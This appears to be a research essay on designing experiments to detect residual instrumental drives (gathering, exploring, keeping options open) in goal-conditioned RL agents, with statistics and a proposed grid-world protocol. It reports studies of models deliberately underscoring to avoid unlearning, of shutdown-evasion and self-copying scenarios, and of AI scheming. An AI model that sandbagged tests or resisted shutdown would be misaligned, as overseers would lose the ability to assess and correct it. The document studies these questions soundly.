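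Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of the Cheese on a Dish levels were separating, agents trained past the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped going to the dish. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match the better training methods. An experimenter who reports p should therefore also report how long the agents trained.

The opposite training mix also causes problems. In the key game, agents that trained only in mazes with many keys and few chests did worse in mazes with few keys and many chests. An agent whose training goals never needed wood would presumably be just as bad at building rafts, and if it didn't gather wood, that would not show that it had learned to check whether its goal required wood.

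### Training on the worst cases

A designer can change the mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied minimax regret training, in which a second program looks for the levels where the agent's regret is largest and trains the agent on them. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that always gathers has a regret of 0 when the goal needs wood and 0.08 when it does not. Its average regret shrinks as p approaches 1, but its largest regret stays at 0.08. The program would therefore keep choosing goals that do not need wood until the agent learned to check whether wood was needed.

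The researchers proved that a policy within ε of the best possible worst case is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels. The guarantee assumes that the program can find or create separating levels and that the reward in them is correct.

In practice, versions of the method usually did better than ordinary training. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were separating. The strongest version, which could make modified copies of levels and had access to the best possible return on each, worked in all three games at every share of separating levels above zero. When it was also allowed to create separating levels, it worked even if the original mix contained none.

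The exception was the key game, where one version estimated the best possible return from the agent's own record and did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely opened its chests quickly by luck in key-rich mazes, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done. In the wood world, a program could calculate the best return exactly from the shortest paths, avoiding this problem. However, the method would be a poor choice for studying how p affects drives, because it changes the mix of goals during training.

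### The order of the goals

Averaging over all of training can also hide the order in which the agent met its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Finally, they tested all 108 agents, including those with only one stage of training, in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.

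Agents trained on one object and then another often still favoured features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and learned to value the new one much less, than they otherwise would have. In those cases, swapping the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more kinds of object, which fits the idea that variety by itself can widen what an agent pursues.

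If the same happens with wood, an agent that trains first on rafts and fences and only later on blue squares might keep a stronger drive than one that trains on all of them together, even with the same p. The evidence is limited because each maze in these training runs contained only one object, so the second stage didn't penalise agents for still preferring the first object. A later goal would penalise gathering if gathering required a detour that lowered the agent's reward.

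### From one goal to many

The formula for the average loss holds for goal-conditioned agents, but the percentages from the games probably do not apply to them. In the games, p was a share of levels under one fixed goal, the agent had no goal description to read, and keys were the only resource.

The games were also an easier test than a held-out goal is, because in most of them the agents had already trained on a few separating levels of the same kind as the test levels. If "stand on the blue square" were the only training goal that punished gathering, the agent might learn just the narrow exception described earlier. Ten different goals that punish gathering might teach it a more general rule at the same p, but an experiment with one fixed goal cannot test this.

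A goal description could make the lesson easier to learn because it states directly what the agent needs. But training puts little pressure on a network to use a description that repeats information already in its observations. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* illustrates this with robots.

That 2026 paper compares robot policies trained with and without a written instruction. On ten tasks that share the same scene, the policy without the instruction succeeded about 9% of the time, no better than guessing. On another set, where each scene makes the task obvious, leaving out the instruction raised success by about 2.7 percentage points. A policy could therefore ignore a redundant instruction without doing worse, though the comparison does not show that policies trained with one do ignore it. Similarly, if a workbench appeared in the wood world only when the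 goal needed wood, an agent could ignore its goal and learn to gather wood whenever it saw a workbench. It would then gather wood under a held-out goal if the test layout had a workbench, even if it had no drive to gather resources.

Sharing the same layouts across all goals removes that cue, but the agent may still pay little attention to its goal early in the episode. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) measured how much of a policy's response to small changes in its inputs came from the goal. Policies responded less to the goal when they were trained on more distant goals or when a share of their training goals was replaced with random ones. These policies also became worse at reaching nearby goals. Knowing a distant goal often does little to help an agent choose its next step. The same is true when every goal begins with a walk to the trees,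 so adding more goals of that kind would give the agent no more reason to read its goal before it sets off.

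## What else could make an agent keep gathering, and how is it ruled out?

An agent that fetches wood on its way to the blue square may have a residual drive to gather. It may also have misunderstood the goal, be keeping wood in case it needs some, or be navigating badly. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by changing the goal, the layout or the agent, because each explanation predicts a different result. Without such controls, the behaviour is weak evidence of its cause. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like failings in AI systems, points out that the same action can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a trained tendency to finish the task, or a real goal of the system's own.

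### Did the agent understand the goal?

An agent may misread a held-out goal because it never met the goal's description in training. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a single agent learns many goals in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. A language model with fixed weights turns each goal's text into numbers, and the agent learns what those numbers mean by playing. A new description produces new numbers, and the agent may respond as it would to the training goal with the most similar numbers. In the wood world, an agent trained on "put up a fence on the green square" might fetch wood for a fence when given the goal "stand on the blue square".

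The experimenter can check this with a matched new goal that does need wood, such as "put up a fence on the blue square". An agent that puts the fence there can follow an unfamiliar description. Fetching wood is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that ignored the description would fetch it too. The experimenter already uses a treeless layout to check the agent's skills, and an agent that walks straight to the blue square in that layout is not acting as if it had to bring wood. In the probe itself, an agent that has misread the goal will probably carry the wood it gathers to the workbench, whereas an agent with a drive will go on to the blue square.

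An agent that succeeds at one goal may fail at another. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists success rates for a goal-conditioned agent after a billion steps of Craftax, averaged over five seeds. The agent always collected one piece of wood, collected nine pieces 98% of the time and made a stone pickaxe 91% of the time, but it never made an iron pickaxe. If it gathered surplus wood while its goal was an iron pickaxe, that would be weak evidence of a drive to gather, because the agent does not know how to reach the goal.

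The same list includes goals that reward gathering itself, such as having nine pieces of wood. Training on these goals would spoil the test in the same way as a lasting bonus for exploration.

Language models misread goals too. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, an Alignment Forum post by Gerson and Aditya, describes a test in which a model reads that if it gets more than half of a set of arithmetic questions right, its developers will make it unlearn things instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly every question right. This looks like self-preservation, but R1's written reasoning often quoted a sentence from the prompt about determining whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the testers wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya removed that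 sentence and rewrote the file that described the consequences, the rate of these low scores fell to 6.5% with one rewrite and 4.2% with another. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

They conclude that confusion about the instructions fully explains the low scores. The experiment does not quite show this, because the rewrites also made the file longer and either marked the passage about consequences as meant for developers or moved it into a list of past changes. A model with a real motive to be deployed would also have started scoring well if it overlooked the passage. A cleaner control would change only the sentence about what the testers want. In a test of gathering, that means rewording the goal without moving the trees.

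### Is it keeping wood in reserve?

An agent may understand the goal and still not be sure that wood is useless. In the choice formula, the help it expects from wood counts towards u. If it acts as if there is a 10% chance that it will need wood to get a reward of 1, u is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The formula contains only the sum of λ and u, so this agent with a λ of 0 takes the same detours as one that is sure wood is useless and has a λ of 0.10.

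Experimenters can design the test to remove most other reasons to gather. In the Craftax set-up of *Anticipating the Consequences*, reaching the selected goal ends the episode and resets the world, and nothing else earns a reward, so wood left over from one goal cannot help with the next. The goal should also stay the same throughout every training episode, because an agent whose goal sometimes changes halfway has good reason to keep some wood. An agent has more reasons to be cautious in a complex world than in a grid with trees. In Craftax, for example, a sword makes zombies easier to kill, so an agent that gathers wood before a long walk may be sensibly preparing to defend itself.

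Changing the reward should reveal any remaining doubt, because doubt gives an agent more reason to gather when the reward is larger. Suppose the blue square gives a reward of 2 instead of 1. The 10% doubt now adds 0.20 to the value of gathering, while a drive with a λ of 0.10 still adds 0.10. Each step still loses 0.02, so each detour loses as much as before. The table shows how often each agent would gather, with τ at 0.05.

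| Extra steps | Price | Drive, payoff 1 or 2 | Insurance, payoff 1 | Insurance, payoff 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 40% | 40% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 23% | 23% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 12% | 12% | 50% |

At the higher payoff, the insuring agent takes the 8-step detour three times as often as the agent with the drive. The detour length that the insuring agent accepts half the time rises from 5 steps to 10. This length is a better measure than how often an agent takes a detour of any one length, because an agent may also choose more noisily when payoffs are larger.

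The agent must receive the payoff as an input, and payoffs must have varied in training. If every training goal had a payoff of 1, the network might ignore that input, and gathering as insurance would then look like a fixed drive. The experimenter can use a goal for which wood is necessary in one episode out of ten, and see whether the agent accepts longer detours when that goal's payoff is higher. Discounting complicates the comparison slightly, because the detour delays a larger reward. With γ at 0.99, doubling the payoff raises the return lost to the 4-step detour from about 0.11 to about 0.14.

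A drive to gather could also grow with the payoff, as insurance does. In training, wood was worth more whenever the goal had a higher payoff, so a network might learn to value each piece of wood at a tenth of the payoff. So if gathering does not increase with the payoff, that is good evidence against insurance, but if it does increase, that is only weak evidence against a drive.

The same test works for keeping options open. An agent that stays on the near side of the locking gate in case its goal changes should give up more steps to do so when the reward for the goal is larger.

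### Is it only a reflex?

The choice formula assumes that the agent weighs wood against steps, but the network might instead have learned a rule like "step towards any tree within two squares". Psychologists would call this a habit. One way to detect it is to start the agent with a full pack. Another is to use a layout where the familiar movement no longer leads to the wood. Suppose a short wall separates the agent from a tree beside its path, so that it has to step away from the tree to get round. An agent acting from habit would walk into the wall, while one that can plan a route to the wood would go round it.

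The way round the wall must add no more than four steps, because an agent with a λ of 0.10 will usually refuse a longer detour too. The experimenter should also run the same layout with a raft as the goal. If the agent cannot get round the wall even when it needs the wood, its failure to do so on the way to the blue square is not evidence of a reflex.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* suggests that reflexes may account for much of what a trained agent does. Its author trained a network of about 5 million parameters for a billion steps of Craftax. The agent earned a reward the first time it completed each of the game's achievements in an episode. It received no description of a goal, so it was not goal-conditioned.

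The author first looked for a goal stored in the network's activations. Simple classifiers read the activations and predicted the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were accurate, but so were classifiers that read only the raw observations, because the surroundings and the pack's contents often make the best next move obvious. Changing the activations in the directions the classifiers had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

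The second attempt worked better. The author retrained copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each on a single new reward, such as killing cows, making torches or gathering wood, and penalised large changes to the weights. Copying only the 500 to 50,000 most changed weights, out of 5 million, into the original network made it do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Retraining on the same reward with five different seeds changed many of the same weights. Copying the weights for two rewards at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

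The author concludes that the agent had "goal-conditioned reflexes", associations between situations and actions that belong to particular goals, and no general ability to plan for an arbitrary goal. Such an agent might gather wood whenever it saw a tree and stop as soon as a wall blocked its way. The result also fits the idea that a tendency to gather could sit in a small part of a network, separate from the rest of its skills, and persist there after it stopped being useful.

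The evidence against planning is limited. The classifiers could detect only information that the network stores in a simple form, and the author calls the results from the copied weights inconclusive. The post also cites studies that found a form of search many steps ahead inside the network of another agent, which was trained by similar trial and error.

An agent that reacts to trees by reflex can still waste a user's resources, but it is easier to stop than one that looks for ways to reach trees, because an agent that searches might also get around obstacles its designers put there on purpose.

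### Can the network's value estimates settle it?

Reading a drive directly from the network would save a lot of testing. Many agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from the current state and so guides the actor's training. If the critic's estimate rose by 0.10 whenever the agent picked up a useless piece of wood, that would not by itself show that λ is 0.10.

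An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why this would be a mistake. They took CoinRun agents trained with the coin always beside the end wall and compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Judging by these estimates, the agent's goal was to reach the end wall.

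The researchers then let the agent walk through the wall. If its goal were to touch the wall, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic trained on the same episodes and shared most of their network, but the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

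Similarly, a critic could give a high value to a full pack because wood came before reward in training, even while the actor walked past the trees. λ describes what the agent gives up, so it depends on the actor's choices. The critic's estimates can still suggest which objects are worth testing. They also matter if training continues, since a critic that overvalues wood could push the actor towards gathering until the critic's estimates improve. Langosco and colleagues found the mismatch in one game, so it may not be common, but one clear case is enough to show that value estimates alone are not reliable evidence of a drive.

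### Is it the look of the tree, or an accident?

An agent may approach a tree because it looks like something that used to lead to reward, whatever it now provides. To test this, the experimenter could include decoys in training, such as dead trunks that look almost like trees but give no wood, along with woodpiles that look quite different but do. In the probe, an agent that responds to appearance would visit a trunk, and one with a drive to gather wood would visit a woodpile.

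An agent's choice may also depend on what it can see rather than what it prefers. In one of the maze games that Langosco and colleagues built, agents that had trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggested that they cared more about colour than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half of the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. Some agents may therefore have gone to the gem because they could not see the line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove these differences, the first agent they trained still preferred the gem, so the preference was real.

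An agent can also step on an object on its way somewhere else. Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an invisible object in the maze and found that an agent stepped on it about 20% of the time while walking to the yellow line. They therefore treated an 80% rate of reaching an object first as a complete preference for it. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin for the same purpose in CoinRun.

The same baseline corrects the estimate for wood. Suppose the agent crosses an invisible tree's square in 20% of episodes and a visible tree's square in 36%. If accidental crossings are equally common in both cases, seeing the tree led the agent to it in (0.36 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 20% of the episodes in which it would otherwise have missed it. Without the correction, the estimate would be 36%, almost twice as high. The baseline has to come from the same layouts, because accidental crossings are common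 in a small maze and rare when the tree lies off every short route.

A preference for one direction can look like a preference for an object. Arghal and colleagues tested their language model for such biases by reflecting, rotating and transposing the grids and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. These grids had no keys, so it is unclear whether the model would still be drawn to the useless key in a rotated grid. An experimenter can run each probe in its original and mirrored forms and check that the agent goes to the tree in both.

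A language model can take the test scene as a hint. Gerson and Aditya describe a guessing game in which the program's code reveals where the answer is stored. Some models read the answer, but a model may think the leak is part of the puzzle, since no careful tester would leave it there by accident. A single key on an otherwise bare grid could likewise seem to be part of the task. Adding several other useless objects, such as lamps and boxes, would make the key less conspicuous.

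### Is it just playing badly?

Some needless gathering is ordinary error. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Nim once made 16 signs in a row, repeatedly asking for an orange. His trainer, Herb Terrace, came to suspect that such apes had only learned that signing more or less at random brought treats sooner.

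Summerfield and colleagues argue that comparing an AI system with perfect behaviour is a poor test, because randomness makes any system fall short of perfection. They criticise a study that counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat. The study's reason was that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but they point out that it might just have played a bad move.

The experimenter should compare how often the trained agent gathers with how often an agent without a drive would gather in the same layout. Hand-programmed agents, like those Barnett proposed for the key game, can provide part of this comparison. One program would take the shortest path to the blue square, another would take any detour that lowers its reward by less than 0.10 per piece of wood, and a third would move at random. If the experimenter's method cannot recover a λ of 0.10 from the program built to have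 it, the method can't be relied on to find one in a trained network.

However, programs do not make the same mistakes as networks. A better baseline for error is a network of the same design trained from scratch on the probe goal alone, so that it was never rewarded for gathering. If this network and the agent trained on many goals both take the 4-step detour in 15% of episodes, the agent's detours are probably errors. If the network takes it in 15% and the agent in 60%, error is an unlikely explanation. But the network will have had far more practice at walking to blue squares, and may make fewer mistakes as a result. The experimenter can allow for this by stopping its training once it walks to the blue square as efficiently as the agent does in layouts without trees.

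Unfamiliarity can cause odd behaviour by itself. Gupta and colleagues retrained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but unusual text, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences. Afterwards, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned under the scoring they used, and a second harmless dataset gave 4.5%. Studies that retrain models on harmful text therefore need to show rates well above these. In the wood world, the experimenter can give the agent the new goal and count how often it visits rocks, which were never useful. If it visits rocks as often as trees, it is probably confused.

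Average performance can also hide incompetence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They note that an agent that gets stuck in fewer than half of the levels could have a median of 4 steps but a mean of 200. The experimenter should therefore look at the whole distribution, not only an average.

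### Would another seed or another design give the same answer?

All of these controls could succeed for one agent without showing much about the training method that produced it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents for each setting, varying only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Nearly all of these agents remained competent, so measuring their performance would not have revealed their different preferences.

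The explanation is that the agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid, and its random seed seems to determine which. When the researchers offered the agents a red line and a green line on plain black backgrounds, roughly half preferred each. These preferences accounted for about 56% of the variation in how the agents chose between the red line and the yellow gem. So most of what looked like a preference for colour or shape came from which grid an agent happened to rely on early in learning.

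Some preferences were much rarer. Among 512 agents that trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If a drive to gather were that rare, testing 10 agents would give about a 2% chance of finding it, and testing 100 about an 18% chance. If none of 10 agents shows a drive, as many as a quarter of all seeds could still produce one. Testing each agent on more levels does not help, because it only measures the same agents more precisely.

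The design of the test can influence the result as much as the seed. Gerson and Aditya advise revising a scenario until models show the behaviour of interest, because they want puzzles for practising how to explain a model's motives, which work only if the behaviour occurs. Shah's team also revised its monster game this way. But to estimate how often drives arise, an experimenter has to keep the design fixed. If no agent had a drive and each design had a 5% chance of seeming to show one, an experimenter who tried 20 designs would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

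Choices made after the data come in can also change the result. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of language-model answers in several reasonable ways, varying the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In a grid experiment, the experimenter similarly chooses how close to a tree counts as a visit and which agents are too incompetent to include.

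Summerfield and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. For a test of drives, the plan would fix the layouts, the detours, the number of seeds and the rule for excluding agents. It would also list the rival explanations and the result that would count against each. *Model Incrimination* describes a protocol for investigating language models that also begins by generating hypotheses. Summerfield and colleagues admit that thorough controls take time, which is a drawback when models change every few months. Pre-registration still lets experimenters adjust the probes on hand-programmed agents and a few trial seeds before they freeze the design and run it once on new seeds.

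## What would a full experiment look like?

Nobody appears to have published the full test in 2025 or 2026 on an agent trained on many goals. A small research group could run it, because a few hundred simple agents in a grid world would be enough. Existing work partly answers the question for exploration, showing that agents trained towards a single hard goal explore without being rewarded for it, and explore less once they can reach the goal reliably.

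### The nearest existing experiments

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. They gave each saved copy the same 76 scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and a second language model judged whether the answers showed that kind of reasoning. The share that did was 25% after training on example answers, reached 46% early in reinforcement learning, and ended at 12%.

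The researchers scored only what the model wrote, and the scenarios did not make the behaviour useless. At the 46% peak, two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Still, a test at the end of training would have missed the rise, which is a good reason to test agents at several stages.

Brown and Young come closer to measuring drives. For each of their 108 maze agents, they gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another rises smoothly with the difference between their scores. The formula used here for λ is of the same kind. Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. So trained agents can choose consistently enough for such a formula to describe them. But Brown and Young did not systematically vary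 how far away the objects were, so their scores cannot be converted into how much return an agent would give up. Their agents also had one goal at a time and no description of it.

In other cases the problem is in the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent trained with a learned reward function to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It did not turn a means into an end by itself, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there.

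### A world that runs fast

The key game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt in JAX is a good starting point. JAX is a programming library that can run many copies of a game on the same processor as the network, which speeds up training. Speed matters because the experiment described here needs 360 agents. At the 30 hours per agent that Langosco and colleagues needed, training them all would take one graphics processor 15 months.

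The network needs a goal description as an extra input. It may also need memory, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents did not have. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent without memory that played Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax builds. Its estimate of future reward generally fell when the researchers added items to its pack, which suggests it was using the pack to track rewards it had already collected. In the wood world, an agent without memory might use a full pack as the signal to head for its goal, and gather wood only to trigger that signal.

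The wood world needs a few new rules:

- Picking up wood is a separate action that takes one turn, so an agent can walk over a tree without gathering.
- An agent carrying any wood loses a turn before every second move.
- The agent cannot drop wood.
- The agent ends the episode with a "done" action, and gets its reward of 1 only if it is in the right place with the right load.

Each turn still reduces the return by 0.02. Thorstad quotes a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1. Setting γ to 0.999 therefore tests the hypothesis fairly, and it adds less than 0.01 to any penalty used below.

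### Goals made of familiar parts

Each goal combines one of eight places with one of five loads. The places include a tree, the river, the workbench and squares of several colours. The loads are one, two or three pieces of wood, nothing, and any load. Of the 40 possible goals, 24 need wood, such as "reach the river carrying two pieces", and 16 do not, such as "reach the red square with any load".

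The experimenter holds out the four goals that combine a tree or the blue square with "nothing" or "any load", and trains the agents on the other 36. An agent may learn what "the blue square" means from goals that need wood, and what "with any load" means from goals about other places, but it never trains on the two together. If it can reach the blue square carrying one piece of wood and the red square with any load, it probably also understands the goal of reaching the blue square with any load.

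The goal "Reach the tree carrying nothing" tests whether an agent can stand where it has always picked up wood without picking any up. If it does pick up wood, it loses the whole reward, since it can't put the wood down again. An agent with a moderate drive to gather resources would end the episode with an empty pack, while one that picks up wood by reflex would fail.

### Training arms

Let p again be the share of training episodes whose goal needs wood. The experimenter trains five groups of agents, or arms, with p set to 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.98 and 1. The values 0.9 and 0.98 fall within the range where training on earlier games largely corrected the agents. The three middle arms use the same 36 goals and differ only in how often the goals that need no wood come up. If the arms used different sets of goals, an arm that saw those goals more often might also see a wider variety of them, and the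 experimenter couldn't tell whether frequency or variety had made the difference.

When p is 0, no goal needs wood, so this arm measures how often agents pick it up by mistake. When p is 1, every goal needs wood.

In a sixth arm, half of the goals need wood, and the agent receives a bonus of 0.10 for its first piece of wood in every episode, whatever its goal. The estimated λ for these agents should be about 0.10. If it is not, the experimenter cannot trust the analysis to detect a drive in other agents.

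Planted bonuses can take over an agent's behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a built-in signal of need that they could satisfy themselves. They ended episodes with the need satisfied but the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal in every setting the researchers checked. With a modest penalty for resetting the signal, the agents solved the task again. The wood bonus avoids this problem because the agent receives it only once per episode.

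*Minding Motivation* (2025) points out that researchers rarely check how bonuses change what an agent does, and often use tasks that agents cannot learn without a bonus, which leaves no normal behaviour to compare against. Agents can learn the wood world without a bonus, so the arm with a p of 0.5 and no bonus serves as the baseline.

If 5% of seeds produce an agent with a drive, 60 seeds per arm give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The experiment would train 360 agents in total, not many more than the 298 that Brown and Young trained.

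### The probe for resources

The experimenter saves copies of each agent at several points in training and freezes their weights. The goal is "reach the blue square with any load", and one tree stands in a corridor that every agent has to walk through. Since nobody has to leave the route to reach the tree, differences in navigation matter little. The experimenter sets the price by moving the tree, because an agent that gathers far from the blue square has to carry its load further:

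| Distance from tree to blue square | Turns lost by gathering | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 14 | 8 | 0.16 |

The agents must know that a load slows them down. The experimenter can check this by giving an agent a goal that needs wood and placing two trees on its route. A competent agent will take wood from the tree nearer to its destination.

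Each frozen copy plays 100 episodes at each price. The experimenter estimates λ by fitting the choice formula to the copy's decisions. If τ is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.005 for an agent with a λ of 0.10 and about 0.01 for an agent with no drive. The experimenter also fits a constant choice rate that doesn't depend on price. If the constant rate fits as well as the formula, the experimenter reports no λ for that agent and records its behavior as a possible reflex.

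The threshold for a drive is the highest λ among the 60 agents in the arm that never needed wood. An agent with no more of a drive than those 60 has a 1 in 61 chance of exceeding it. On average, about one agent per arm would do so by chance, so a single high score is weak evidence of a drive. The experimenter should report all 60 values of λ for each arm, not only their average.

The experimenter repeats the probes with a reward of 2 to distinguish insurance from a drive. This requires training the agent with both rewards. Some episodes should also start with a full pack, to identify reflexes.

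### The probe for exploration

Testing for a drive to explore requires separate agents with memory, trained in a corridor with six rooms. In most training episodes, the agent has to enter rooms until it finds its goal. Entering a room for the first time incurs a penalty, which varies between episodes and is visible to the agent. In the other episodes, an always accurate marker over a door shows where the goal is.

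The probe uses a held-out goal. The marker is over the last door, so the agent passes five rooms it has no reason to enter. These rooms are empty, and the experimenter changes the layout after every episode, so nothing the agent sees in them can help it now or later. Walking in and out takes two turns, so entering a room carries a penalty of 0.04 plus the fee. Fees of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 give total penalties from 0.04 to 0.16.

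The arms vary the share of training episodes that have no marker, just as the wood arms vary p. An agent may still look into rooms because it doubts the marker. The experimenter can test for this by doubling the reward.

### Exploring without a reward for it

An agent can explore even if nothing has ever rewarded it for exploring. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) trained agents that never received any reward. Their critic learns to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a given later state, rather than the expected return. It learns this by distinguishing states that followed the action from states drawn at random. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal. Liu and colleagues' only change to this existing method was to make the agent aim for one hard goal whenever it collected experience, even before it had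 ever come close to that goal.

The experiments used a spiral maze and three tasks for a simulated robot arm: moving a block between bins, putting a lid on a box and putting a peg in a hole. An agent moving at random never succeeded at any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes. The trained agents, averaged over five seeds, first succeeded after 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. On the way they learned to move the hand, then to push the object and then to lift it. They also did things that did not obviously help, such as flipping the lid over. They did better than agents that practised on a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people.

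Liu and colleagues also measured whether the exploring stopped. They divided the space into small cells and counted how many the object had visited by each point in training. The count grew more slowly as the agents succeeded more often. It levelled off early for the lid and the peg, which the agents mastered early, but didn't begin to level off until the end of training for the block, which took longer. The count would have slowed eventually anyway as fewer unvisited cells remained, but the difference in timing suggests that success was at least part of the reason.

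Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. The agent heads for places that its network represents as similar to the goal. When it visits a place and does not find the goal, training makes that place look less like the goal, so the agent tries somewhere else. Once it finds the goal, training makes the places along the successful path look more like it, and the agent repeats the path. They tested this with a simplified version of the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The states the agent visited most often tended to look less like the goal before the first successes and more like it afterwards.

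On this evidence, exploration mostly fades once the agent has found its goal, as the competence explanation predicts. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it also seemed to head for the goal and get stuck instead of exploring widely.

But the agents in these experiments were still learning, so the results do not show what a frozen agent would do with a new goal. A frozen critic cannot learn that a room is empty, so an agent that relies on such learning to explore might keep returning to the same wrong room or stop exploring. Its failure to explore would then be weak evidence about its drives.

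Bastankhah and colleagues also found detours that an experimenter could mistake for exploring. When they altered the agent's representation of one patch of a maze to match its representation of the goal, the agent visited the patch far more often, often detouring through it even in episodes where it reached the real goal. An agent that enters a needless room may likewise be chasing something that resembles its goal. The experimenter can check this by changing how the needless rooms look and seeing whether the agent still enters them.

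Single-goal agents would make a useful extra arm, but the experimenter could not estimate λ for them in units of return, because they have never received any return. The experimenter could only count their extra steps and the unnecessary rooms they enter.

### The probe for keeping options open

In Thorstad's account of Turner and colleagues' theorem, agents tend to avoid shutting down because it leaves them no further choices. A door that locks permanently similarly removes some of an agent's choices.

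The agents for this probe train in a hall with three doors. The goal is behind one of them, and a sign at the far end of the hall shows which. In some training episodes, the agent has to choose which doors to keep open before it can read the sign, and the others lock for the rest of the episode. Each open door carries an upkeep penalty of 0.10 but adds one in three to the agent's chance of reaching the goal, so it is well worth keeping open. In other episodes, the agent can read the sign from the start.

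The probe uses a held-out goal and puts the sign in plain view. A competent agent keeps one door open. An agent with a drive to keep its options open also keeps the other two open, as long as the upkeep on each is below its λ. The experimenter varies the upkeep from 0.02 to 0.16 and ensures that the agent cannot change goals or stay in the hall after reaching its first goal.

If doors stay open and charge upkeep until the agent closes them, an agent that does nothing will look as if it has a drive to keep options open. If doors instead lock unless the agent pays, the same agent will look competent. Half of the agents should therefore train and be tested under the first rule, and the other half under the second. Agents with the drive would keep needless doors open under either rule.

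### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for the wood probes. The half-way price is the price at which an agent gathers wood half the time. "Errors only" means that an agent gathers wood no more often than agents that never needed it.

| Arm | Pure competence | Pure drive | Insurance | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | Errors only | Errors only | Errors only | Errors only |
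| p = 0.5 | Errors only | λ near zero | Half-way price near zero | Few pick-ups, equally common at every price |
| p = 0.9 | Errors only | λ low, same for both rewards | Half-way price low, doubles with the reward | Some pick-ups, equally common at every price |
| p = 0.98 | Errors only | λ higher, same for both rewards | Half-way price higher, doubles with the reward | Many pick-ups, equally common at every price |
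| p = 1 | Errors only, if the agent understands the goal | Highest λ, same for both rewards | Highest half-way price, doubles with the reward | Pick-ups in nearly every episode |
| p = 0.5, planted bonus | Half-way price of 0.10 for both rewards | 0.10 or more, same for both rewards | 0.10 or more, rises with the reward | Pick-ups equally common at every price |

Every explanation except pure competence predicts more gathering as p rises, so a rising trend cannot distinguish between the other three, but the responses to price and reward can. The same table applies to exploring and keeping options open if p is the share of training episodes without a marker or a visible sign.

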